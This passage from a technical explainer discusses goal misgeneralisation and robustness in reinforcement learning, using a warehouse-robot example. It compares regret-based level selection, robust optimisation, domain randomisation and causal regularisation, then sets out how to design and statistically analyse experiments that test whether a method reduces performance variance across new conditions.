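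The third assumption is that the policy can see everything relevant about the level. Suppose shelves hide the dock in some warehouses, and the robot has time to try only one end of the hall. Its best strategy against an adversary is to pick an end at random, which gives a regret of 0.5. A policy that also has a regret of 0.5 in every other warehouse has the same maximum regret, so the objective doesn't reward improvement there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker bound for such cases and point to a refinement of the objective that could address the problem.

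They also prove the converse, that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal under every mixture is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible maximum regret. Like Richens and Everitt's theorem, this result holds regardless of how the policy was trained.

### How the adversary finds levels

No program can search every mixture of levels, so practical methods keep a store of promising ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two.

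Robust prioritised level replay (PLR) sometimes draws new levels from the designers' generator and estimates the policy's regret on each. It stores the levels with the highest estimated regret, up to 4,096 in these experiments. At other times, it trains the policy on stored levels and updates their regret estimates. It can only replay levels that the generator has already produced.

ACCEL does the same but also edits copies of the levels it has just used for training, so one useful level can produce many similar ones. It makes twelve small random edits to each copy, such as adding a wall or changing the starting position, and keeps the copy in the store if its estimated regret is high enough.

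Both methods need to estimate regret, which requires an estimate of the best achievable return. The practical estimator subtracts the policy's current average return from the highest return that any attempt at that level has earned. The other estimator, which represents a better one than designers would normally have, calculates the best return exactly with an algorithm that solves the maze.

### Results in three mazes

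The experiments used mazes on a 13 by 13 grid, modelled on the games of Langosco and colleagues. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in the training mixture from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, then tested on 256 levels from the distinguishing generator.

| Maze | Ordinary training levels | Distinguishing levels | Share at which domain randomisation worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | The cheese is in the top left corner | The cheese can be anywhere | About 10% |
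| Cheese on a dish | The cheese is on the dish | The cheese and dish are placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests | About 10% |

In the corner maze, every regret-based method avoided goal misgeneralisation when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing, and some avoided it at lower shares too. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three mazes at every share above zero. PLR with the practical estimator was generally the weakest of the regret-based methods. In nearly every case, the adversary chose distinguishing levels more often than they occurred in the underlying mixture, as the theory predicts.

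Regret-based training took almost twice as long for the same number of training steps, because the program also has to try out levels it doesn't train on. This extra computation doesn't seem to explain its success. When distinguishing levels were very rare in the dish maze, domain randomisation with 1.5 billion steps was less robust than most regret-based methods with 200 million.

The dish maze also shows why domain randomisation needed fewer distinguishing levels in one game than in another. The agent's input had six identical copies of the dish's position and only one of the cheese's, which made the dish easier to learn. With a single copy of the dish's position, even domain randomisation was fairly robust when the share of distinguishing levels was low. Extra copies made agents trained with domain randomisation much more likely to learn the proxy, but had little effect on agents trained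 with the regret-based methods. The share of distinguishing levels that designers need therefore depends on how prominent the proxy is, which they may not know.

The regret-based methods also failed when the training mixture had no distinguishing levels, unless ACCEL's edits could create them. In the main experiments, the edits could not change whether a level was distinguishing. With edits that could also move the cheese, ACCEL avoided goal misgeneralisation even when the starting mixture had no distinguishing levels, but someone still had to make the cheese's position editable.

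The researchers also came close to measuring variation across conditions by running one trained policy from each setting in 122 mazes that differed only in where the cheese was. Policies from the more advanced methods succeeded at more of the positions, but some still failed at certain ones. The paper shows these results as heat maps without calculating a variance, and each method had one training seed.

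### Why domain randomisation won in keys and chests

In keys and chests, domain randomisation did better than ACCEL with the practical estimator. The distinguishing levels have only three chests, so an agent that wastes time collecting keys is unlikely to get a high return there by luck, and the highest recorded return is well below what is possible. The estimated regret is therefore too low, and the adversary selects too few of the levels the agent most needs. ACCEL's edits apparently made this worse by filling the store with copies of the wrong levels. Domain randomisation doesn't estimate regret, so it kept drawing distinguishing levels at their original rate.

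The same thing could happen to the robot. If it always drives to the lamp and has never reached the dock in a certain warehouse, its best and average returns there are both 0. Its estimated regret is therefore 0, although the true regret is close to 1.

Other estimates have their own problems. Some recent methods prioritize levels by "learnability", which *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) defines as $p(1-p)$ for a success rate $p$. Learnability is highest for levels the agent solves half the time. But *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that it is zero for a level the agent never solves, even if the level is solvable. Designers can instead train a second policy to estimate the best achievable return, but a good estimate takes many training steps, which leaves fewer for testing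 other environments.

### Preparing for the worst dynamics

Robust optimisation is an older approach that also uses an adversary, but this one minimises return instead of maximising regret. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the subject, mostly treats the reward as known and the transition probabilities as uncertain. The designers specify a set of plausible dynamics $\mathcal{P}$ and look for the policy with the best worst-case return:

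$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\; V_P(\pi), \qquad \mathcal{P} = \big\{P : d\big(P_{s,a},\, P^0_{s,a}\big) \leq \delta \ \text{for every } s, a\big\}$$

This form of the set comes from *Session-Level Dynamic Ad Load Optimization using Offline Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025). $P^0_{s,a}$ is the training environment's distribution over next states after action $a$ in state $s$, $d$ measures the difference between two distributions, and $\delta$ is the largest difference the set allows. The adversary can choose the worst case separately for every state and action. For the robot, this could mean a floor that is as slippery as possible everywhere it drives, which may be worse than any real floor.

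The choice of $\delta$ can lower the robot's return. Suppose the robot can reach the dock in 20 steps by a ramp or in 40 by a level detour. With a discount factor of 0.99, the returns are 0.82 for the ramp and 0.67 for the detour, but a slip on the ramp ends the episode with a return of zero. The designers estimate a 5 per cent chance of a slip and allow for an error of $\delta$ in either direction.

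| | Ramp | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Average return if the estimate is right | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Worst-case return, $\delta = 0.1$ | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Worst-case return, $\delta = 0.2$ | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Highest regret, $\delta = 0.2$ | 0.06 | 0.15 |

With $\delta = 0.1$, the robust policy takes the ramp. With $\delta = 0.2$, it takes the detour, which lowers average return by 0.11 if the original estimate was right. The detour's return has no variance across floors, so the change would look like an improvement if only variance were measured. A regret-minimising designer choosing between the two routes would keep the ramp even with $\delta = 0.2$, because the detour loses more return on a good floor than the ramp loses on a bad one.

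Good measurements of this drawback are scarce. *PrivilegedDreamer* (2025) states that even domain randomisation tends to produce overly conservative policies on difficult problems with a wide range of dynamics or rewards, but gives no figures. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested an extreme case by changing the adversary in two of their mazes to minimise return instead of maximising regret. In the corner maze, for most training mixtures, about 80 per cent of the levels the adversary stored were impossible to solve, compared with about 18 per cent of the ordinary levels from the generator. The agents performed badly even in ordinary levels, probably because they rarely received any reward to learn from. A regret-maximising adversary avoids impossible levels because no agent can score above zero in them, so their regret is zero. These experiments varied the maze rather than the dynamics, and a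 training set without impossible tasks should harm performance less.

Preparing for the worst dynamics would also not help with the lamp, which is part of the initial state. The robot could learn to drive on every kind of floor and still drive to the lamp. The state-swapping method of Ding and colleagues is closer to what the robot needs. It is a causal version of robust optimisation that varies the combinations of features instead of the dynamics.

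### Whether randomisation is a causal method

A simulator that places the lamp by coin toss, regardless of where the dock is, performs the intervention $do(L)$ before every episode. The lamp's position then no longer predicts reward in the training data.

Ahmed and colleagues likewise treat changes to the variables in CausalWorld as interventions on a causal model. In *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2020) extend the argument to data augmentation, or training on altered copies of the data. They show how alterations can imitate an intervention and weaken a spurious correlation, which lets them choose augmentations without relying only on trial and error.

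Mozifian and colleagues prove that an alteration is valid if it leaves the rewards and dynamics unchanged, so that the altered environment differs from the original only in appearance. The alterations need not look realistic. A bizarre tabletop texture is fine as long as tabletops also vary in the real world. But if the robot has to reach a red target, changing the target's colour makes the image inconsistent with the reward.

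Randomisation therefore acts on the data as a causal intervention, although nobody has to write down a causal model. With a simulator, designers don't have to sort causal features from spurious ones either. They can move the lamp and the dock independently, and the simulator will still give the reward at the dock because its code already contains the causal model. Altering recorded data is riskier because nothing recalculates the reward. If someone pastes the dock into a different part of an old image, the recorded reward will be wrong.

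Randomisation can also hurt performance in the same way as a causal mask. A policy trained with lamps placed entirely at random will ignore the lamp even where shelves hide the dock. If most real electricians hang the lamp over the dock, the policy will do worse in those places than one trained the ordinary way.

### Comparisons with causal methods

The penalties on differences between environments also need varied training data, so the practical question is whether a penalty adds anything once the data is varied. No reinforcement learning study seems to have compared causal regularisation with both domain randomisation and regret-based training, on equal budgets and over several held-out conditions.

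Mozifian and colleagues come closest. They trained simulated robot arms from images with randomised colours and textures. The baseline, DrQ, also used randomly cropped and shifted images. Their method, IBIT, added an objective that gives two images similar internal representations if they lead to similar rewards and future states. A second version also included the V-REx penalty. In simulation, over ten seeds, the added objectives generally improved performance in unfamiliar surroundings, except on one task where every method struggled.

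They then ran the best policy from each method ten times on a real arm, which had to touch a target. IBIT succeeded eight times, the version with V-REx seven times and DrQ five times. Ten trials per method are too few to distinguish the methods, since Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.35 for eight against five. V-REx showed no sign of improving on IBIT, and the researchers found that it made training volatile. IBIT's performance also depended on settings chosen for each task, so some of its advantage in simulation may come from tuning.

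A more direct comparison comes from imitation learning. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a simulated two-armed robot to pick up a red cube and pass it from one hand to the other. Six irrelevant cubes lay on the table in fixed positions during training but were absent from the test.

Their method, Causal-ACT, trains the policy with random masks over its image features. It then runs the trained policy with different masks and keeps the one expected to earn the highest score. For domain randomisation, they instead recorded demonstrations with between one and six extra cubes in varied colours and positions. These are the success rates in the test, averaged over three seeds:

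| Method | Completed transfers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 23% |
| Randomised, always six extra cubes | 34% |
| Randomised, usually five or six | 48% |
| Randomised, more often many than few | 61% |
| Randomised, one to six equally often | 91% |
| Causal-ACT | 82% |
| Causal-ACT with a random mask | 48% |

Causal-ACT beat three of the four versions of domain randomisation but lost to the one whose scenes most resembled the test. None of the randomised scenes had an empty table, so the best version also faced something new. The ranking depends on how well the designers guessed which scenes to include. Causal-ACT needed no new demonstrations, an advantage when demonstrations are expensive, although its search for a mask requires scored trial runs.

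The random-mask control raised the success rate from 23 to 48 per cent, so over 40 per cent of Causal-ACT's improvement didn't depend on choosing the right features. The study tested only one altered condition, so it can't show which approach performs more consistently across conditions.

Designers can also combine the two approaches by using causal information to choose the training environments. In *Causal-Paced Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2025) train groups of networks to reconstruct states and actions and to predict next states and rewards. They then prioritize tasks on which the networks disagree, interpreting disagreement as a sign that a task has an unfamiliar causal structure.

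They compared this with CURROT, the method it extends, which chooses tasks without the disagreement score. When steering a point through a gate, their agents reached a return of 6.17, against 5.6 for CURROT. On a walking task with many impossible obstacles, their agents peaked at 131 but finished at 102, while CURROT finished at 124. The reduced variance they report on an easier walking task is between training runs. How causal the signal is is also debatable, because networks can disagree about anything unfamiliar, including a new feature that has no effect on reward.

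## Designing an experiment that can detect lower variance

Many of the experiments so far tested each policy in only one altered condition, so they could not measure variance across conditions. Engineers who want to know whether causal regularisation makes their own policy steadier will probably have to run the test themselves. For the warehouse robot, they might test whether a particular penalty lowers the variance of its average success rate across new warehouses. They would need enough warehouses to estimate that variance, and enough controls to show whether causal structure explains any reduction.

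### Sampling the conditions

The engineers first describe the family of warehouses that the claim covers, then draw test warehouses from it at random, because results from hand-picked warehouses may not apply to any others. CausalWorld, the block-moving benchmark by Ahmed and colleagues, is a useful template because its variables take different values in training and testing, with no overlap. A tester can give test values to one variable, which isolates its effect, or to all of them at once.

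Some draws should break a spurious link, and others should change causal features. In one group of warehouses, the lamp hangs at a random distance from the dock and everything else resembles training. In the other, the lamp stays over the dock, but the halls are longer or the docks are in unfamiliar places. The penalty should help in the first group. If it helps just as much in the second, it has probably improved the policy in general, and the causal explanation looks doubtful. The second group also shows whether the penalty has removed something the robot needs.

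It is best to analyse the groups separately, because the variance of a pooled set depends on the mix of groups. Suppose a robot succeeds 90 per cent of the time when the lamp is over the dock and 10 per cent of the time when it is not. The variance of its success rate across warehouses, in squared percentage points, is 1,600 if half the warehouses have a misplaced lamp and 576 if a tenth do. Where the warehouses differ in difficulty, regret should replace the success rate. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns about tests of AI coding systems, no sample-size formula can make up for important cases that the test leaves out.

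### The controls

The penalised policy needs four others for comparison.

| Control | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| The same network without the penalty | Whether the penalty has any effect |
| A correct mask, supplied by the engineers | How much the penalty could have achieved |
| A random mask that hides equally many features | Whether it matters which features the policy loses |
| Domain randomisation with equal compute | Whether varied training does as well without a causal method |

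The correct mask serves the same purpose as the supplied mask in CausalPPO. If even this mask fails to lower the variance, the test warehouses probably don't break any shortcut that the policy uses, so the penalty's failure there would be little evidence against it. The engineers should draw a new random mask for each training seed. Otherwise one unlucky draw, such as a mask that hides the dock, could determine the result of the comparison.

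Domain randomisation must not use the values reserved for testing. For example, the lamp could hang up to five metres from the dock in training and farther away in the test. The penalised policy would train in a few warehouses from the same training range.

The methods also need equal compute, and the fairest budget for the robot is total computing time, including tuning, rather than the number of settings tried. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, compared ways of choosing settings for image and text classifiers. One needed three training runs per candidate setting and another needed one, so testing the same number of candidates gave the first three times as much training.

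Without the right control, researchers can easily attribute a result to the wrong cause. In the ball-fetching task that Reveron-Fonseca studied, a network with memory beat a small network without memory by 34 percentage points on new maps. But a larger memoryless network that also received the time elapsed in the episode did nearly as well as the one with memory. The elapsed time accounted for 78 per cent of the gap and the extra size for 9 per cent, leaving 13 per cent for other effects of memory.

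### Tuning without the test conditions

The engineers still have to choose the strength of the penalty without looking at the test warehouses. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that a method is incomplete without a procedure for choosing its settings. In their DomainBed comparisons, they tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and test environment. They repeated the study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, since a method can win merely because its random search was lucky.

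One valid way to choose settings is to hold back some data from every training environment and pick the settings that do best on all of it together. Another is to leave out each training environment in turn. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) describes a third, which is to reserve a separate environment for tuning. In some of its tests, the spurious correlation in that environment was weaker than in training but less disrupted than in the final test. For the robot, the tuning environment could be a warehouse where the lamp hangs a moderate distance from the dock.

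A study by Zaveri gives little reason to trust steady performance across the training environments as a guide to new conditions when choosing settings. Zaveri tested a similar rule on image classifiers, first shortlisting the 16 best of 64 candidates by ordinary validation. The rule then picked the one with the highest mean accuracy minus standard deviation when each training domain was left out in turn. Zaveri fixed the rule before testing it on two new data sets with 14 domains. Compared with ordinary validation, it changed accuracy by +0.1 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.7 to +1.0, and did worse in nine domains. The study measured accuracy rather than variance.

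Experimenters should put as much effort into tuning the controls as into tuning the penalty. On one task in *CRAX*, narrowing PPO's clipping range from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, above that of another method that had scored higher before the change.

Once the settings are final, the engineers write down how they will analyze the results, and only then open the test set. Reveron-Fonseca kept 64 new maps sealed until the analysis was fixed, using software that prevented them from being reopened for a different analysis.

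### Estimating the variance

Suppose the engineers train one version of the policy with five seeds and test all five policies in the same eight warehouses. This crossed design gives 40 average success rates, which they can describe as

$$y_{sc} = \mu + a_s + b_c + d_{sc}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_s$ is how much better or worse seed $s$ does across all warehouses, and $b_c$ is how much easier or harder warehouse $c$ is for policies trained this way. The remainder $d_{sc}$ includes how well the policy from seed $s$ suits warehouse $c$ in particular, plus chance differences between episodes.

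The quantity of interest is the variance of $b_c$. Averaging over the seeds gives one mean for each warehouse, but the variance of those eight means is too large, because every mean still contains some of the remainder. With $S$ seeds, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat{\sigma}^2_{\text{cond}} = \mathrm{Var}_c(\bar{y}_c) - \frac{MS_{sc}}{S}$$

$MS_{sc}$ is the seed-by-condition mean square, which estimates the variance of the remainder. To compute it, the engineers take each of the 40 success rates, subtract its seed's average and its warehouse's average, and add back the overall average. They square the results, sum them and divide by (5 − 1) × (8 − 1) = 28.

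If the variance of the eight means is 400 and the mean square is 500, the estimate is

$$400 - \frac{500}{5} = 400 - 100 = 300$$

The standard deviation between warehouses is therefore about 17 percentage points instead of 20.

Without the correction, a penalty that only made training more repeatable could appear to make policies steadier across warehouses. If the penalty cut the mean square from 500 to 100 but left the true variance at 300, the uncorrected estimate would fall from about 400 to about 320.

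The 300 measures the strengths and weaknesses that the five policies share. The company deploys only one policy, so the relevant figure is the variance of each policy across warehouses, averaged over seeds, which here is 300 + 500 = 800. Part of the 500 comes from chance differences between episodes. At a success rate of 80 per cent, chance adds 16 to the variance of each measurement with 100 episodes, and 160 with 10. Subtracting this part from the 800 leaves the variance in a typical policy's true success rate across warehouses.

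The estimate of the shared variance can fall below zero, for example when two training runs each succeed in the warehouses where the other fails. Reveron-Fonseca reports negative estimates as zero, which is reasonable for a single method. A comparison between methods should use the original estimates, because raising only the negative ones to zero would bias the difference.

Chan and colleagues divide their measures of variability by a measure of performance because algorithms with higher scores tend to vary more. This makes sense across games with different scoring systems. Here every version has the same task and scale, and dividing by the mean could make a policy look steadier just because its mean had risen.

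### How many conditions the test needs

Eight warehouses are very few for comparing variances. Suppose the engineers test the penalised and unpenalised policies in separate sets of eight and compare the variances of the warehouse means with a standard F-test. According to LibreTexts' *Statistical Table- F Distribution*, the larger variance must be at least 4.99 times the smaller for a two-sided test to be significant at the 5 per cent level. A one-sided test for a reduction still requires a ratio of 3.79. If the unpenalised variance is 400, the penalised variance must be about 80 or lower for the two-sided test to be significant.

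This test would usually miss a real improvement. If the penalty cut the variance to a quarter, the test would detect the change about 39 per cent of the time. It would detect a halving about 13 per cent of the time, and detecting a halving 80 per cent of the time would take roughly 65 warehouses for each method.

These figures assume that the warehouse means are normally distributed, which is unlikely for a robot that nearly always succeeds in some warehouses and nearly always fails in others. Tests that rely less on normality still have low power with so little data. In simulations with five observations per group, *A bootstrap test for equality of variances* (2018) found an average power of 26 per cent for the best test and 8 per cent for Levene's, a common alternative to the F-test.

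Training more seeds won't solve it either. Going from 5 seeds to 50 would shrink the correction in the example from 100 to 10, but there would still be only eight warehouses. Reveron-Fonseca found that even 64 maps were too few to estimate the memoryless network's success on new maps to within 5 percentage points, however many seeds were used. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in comparing language models. With the same total number of generated answers, a test had power 0.88 when the answers were spread over 4,000 problems and 0.49 when they were spread over 1,000.

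Adding conditions in a simulator takes little compute because it requires no extra training. Testing five policies for 100 episodes in each of 65 simulated warehouses takes 32,500 episodes. With real warehouses, the engineers may be able to detect only very large reductions in variance.

Detecting a difference in mean performance still takes many seeds. At the run-to-run variation measured in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, detecting a 5-point improvement takes 16 seeds per method and a 2-point improvement takes about 100. The relevant spread is between independent training runs, not between saved copies from one run. A few seeds can also understate that spread. On two tasks in *CRAX*, the confidence interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results. Failed runs should also stay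 in the data, since *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that researchers seldom have grounds for dropping outliers.

### Testing both methods in the same conditions

The engineers can get more from the same eight warehouses by testing both methods in all of them. A cluttered hall will probably lower both scores, and a paired test can take that shared difficulty into account. Arratia, Cabaña and colleagues (2025), in *The Morgan-Pitman Test of Equality of Variances*, use such a test to compare the errors of two prediction models on the same data. If $X$ and $Y$ are the two methods' average scores in a warehouse, then

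$$\mathrm{Cov}(X+Y,\; X-Y) = \mathrm{Var}(X) - \mathrm{Var}(Y)$$

The variances are therefore equal exactly when the sums and the differences are uncorrelated. With eight warehouses, a correlation stronger than about 0.71 in either direction is significant at the 5 per cent level. The variance ratio this requires depends on how closely the two methods' scores follow each other:

| Correlation between the two methods' scores | Smallest significant variance ratio |
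|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8 |
| 0.5 | 4.8 |
| 0.8 | 3.1 |
| 0.9 | 2.3 |

Pairing helps a lot when the same warehouses are hard for both methods. A successful penalty may weaken the correlation between their scores, because the unpenalised robot fails wherever the lamp is misplaced and the penalised one doesn't. Pairing therefore doesn't remove the need to test in more warehouses. The basic test is unreliable when extreme scores are common, and Arratia and colleagues give a corrected version for such data.

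The engineers can also estimate the uncertainty by resampling the warehouses, a form of bootstrap:

1. Draw eight warehouses at random from the eight tested, allowing repeats.
2. Take both methods' scores from the warehouses drawn, with all the seeds.
3. Calculate each method's corrected variance and record the difference.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95 per cent of the differences as the interval.

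Using the same draw for both methods preserves the pairing. Because a draw can include the same warehouse more than once, the resampled variances are an eighth too small on average, so the engineers should multiply them by 8/7. With so few warehouses, the interval will still tend to be too narrow. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a reinforcement learning experiment in which a bootstrap comparison of fewer than ten runs gave false positives about 10 per cent of the time, instead of the intended 5 per cent.

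The engineers should also resample seeds when estimating the difference in mean success, because a lucky seed can raise the score in every warehouse. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, resamples the rows and columns of a table separately and keeps the cells where they meet. No bootstrap is exact for crossed data, but this one usually overestimates the standard error slightly. In the example with variances of 300 and 500, and with no seed better overall than another, the true standard error of the mean is 7.1 percentage points. Owen's method would give about 7.9. Treating the 40 success rates as independent would give about 4.3, which is far too low.

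Standard statistical tools for reinforcement learning often measure uncertainty across training runs but not across environments. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games and showed that scores from three to five runs can be badly misleading. They recommend a bootstrap that resamples the runs within each game and keeps the list of games fixed. It estimates how much the result would change with new training runs on the same games, but not under new conditions. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) compares its methods on a shared set of 50 seeds and resamples only those seeds. That is unusually thorough for a causal method, but its intervals don't cover new environments either.

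### When lower variance counts as a gain

The engineers should publish the score for each warehouse, since averages can hide large differences. Chen and colleagues compared language models trained at different levels of difficulty and found that the models' overall averages were nearly identical, even though their results at each level differed substantially.

The interquartile mean, a popular summary, is particularly unsuitable here because it drops the highest and lowest quarters of the scores before averaging. If the robot fails in two warehouses out of eight, those failures are the lowest quarter, so the mean excludes them. Agarwal and colleagues recommend it because it gives stable rankings from few runs. They also suggest graphing the share of scores above each possible value, which keeps the failures visible.

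The single lowest score is an unreliable measure of the worst case because it may reflect bad luck in one warehouse. The engineers could instead average the scores from the worst quarter of the warehouses, much as Chan and colleagues do with training runs and episodes.

Lower variance counts as a gain only if mean and worst-case performance don't fall too far, so before the test the engineers also decide how large a loss they would tolerate, such as 2 percentage points in the mean and 5 in the worst quarter. They conclude that performance has held up only if the whole confidence interval for each loss is within its limit. A statistically insignificant difference isn't enough, because a small experiment can miss a serious loss. Similarly, a confidence interval for the change in variance that includes zero doesn't show that the penalty has no effect.

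Suppose the unpenalised robot has a mean success rate of 70 per cent, a worst-quarter average of 48 and a variance of 300, and the penalty lowers the variance to 100. If the mean is now 71 and the worst-quarter average is 59, and their intervals are within the limits, the penalty has made the robot steadier by improving it where it was weak. Comparisons with the random mask and domain randomisation then show whether causal structure produced the improvement. If the mean has dropped to 60 and the worst-quarter average is still 48, the variance fell only because the robot got worse in the easy warehouses, which is not a gain.
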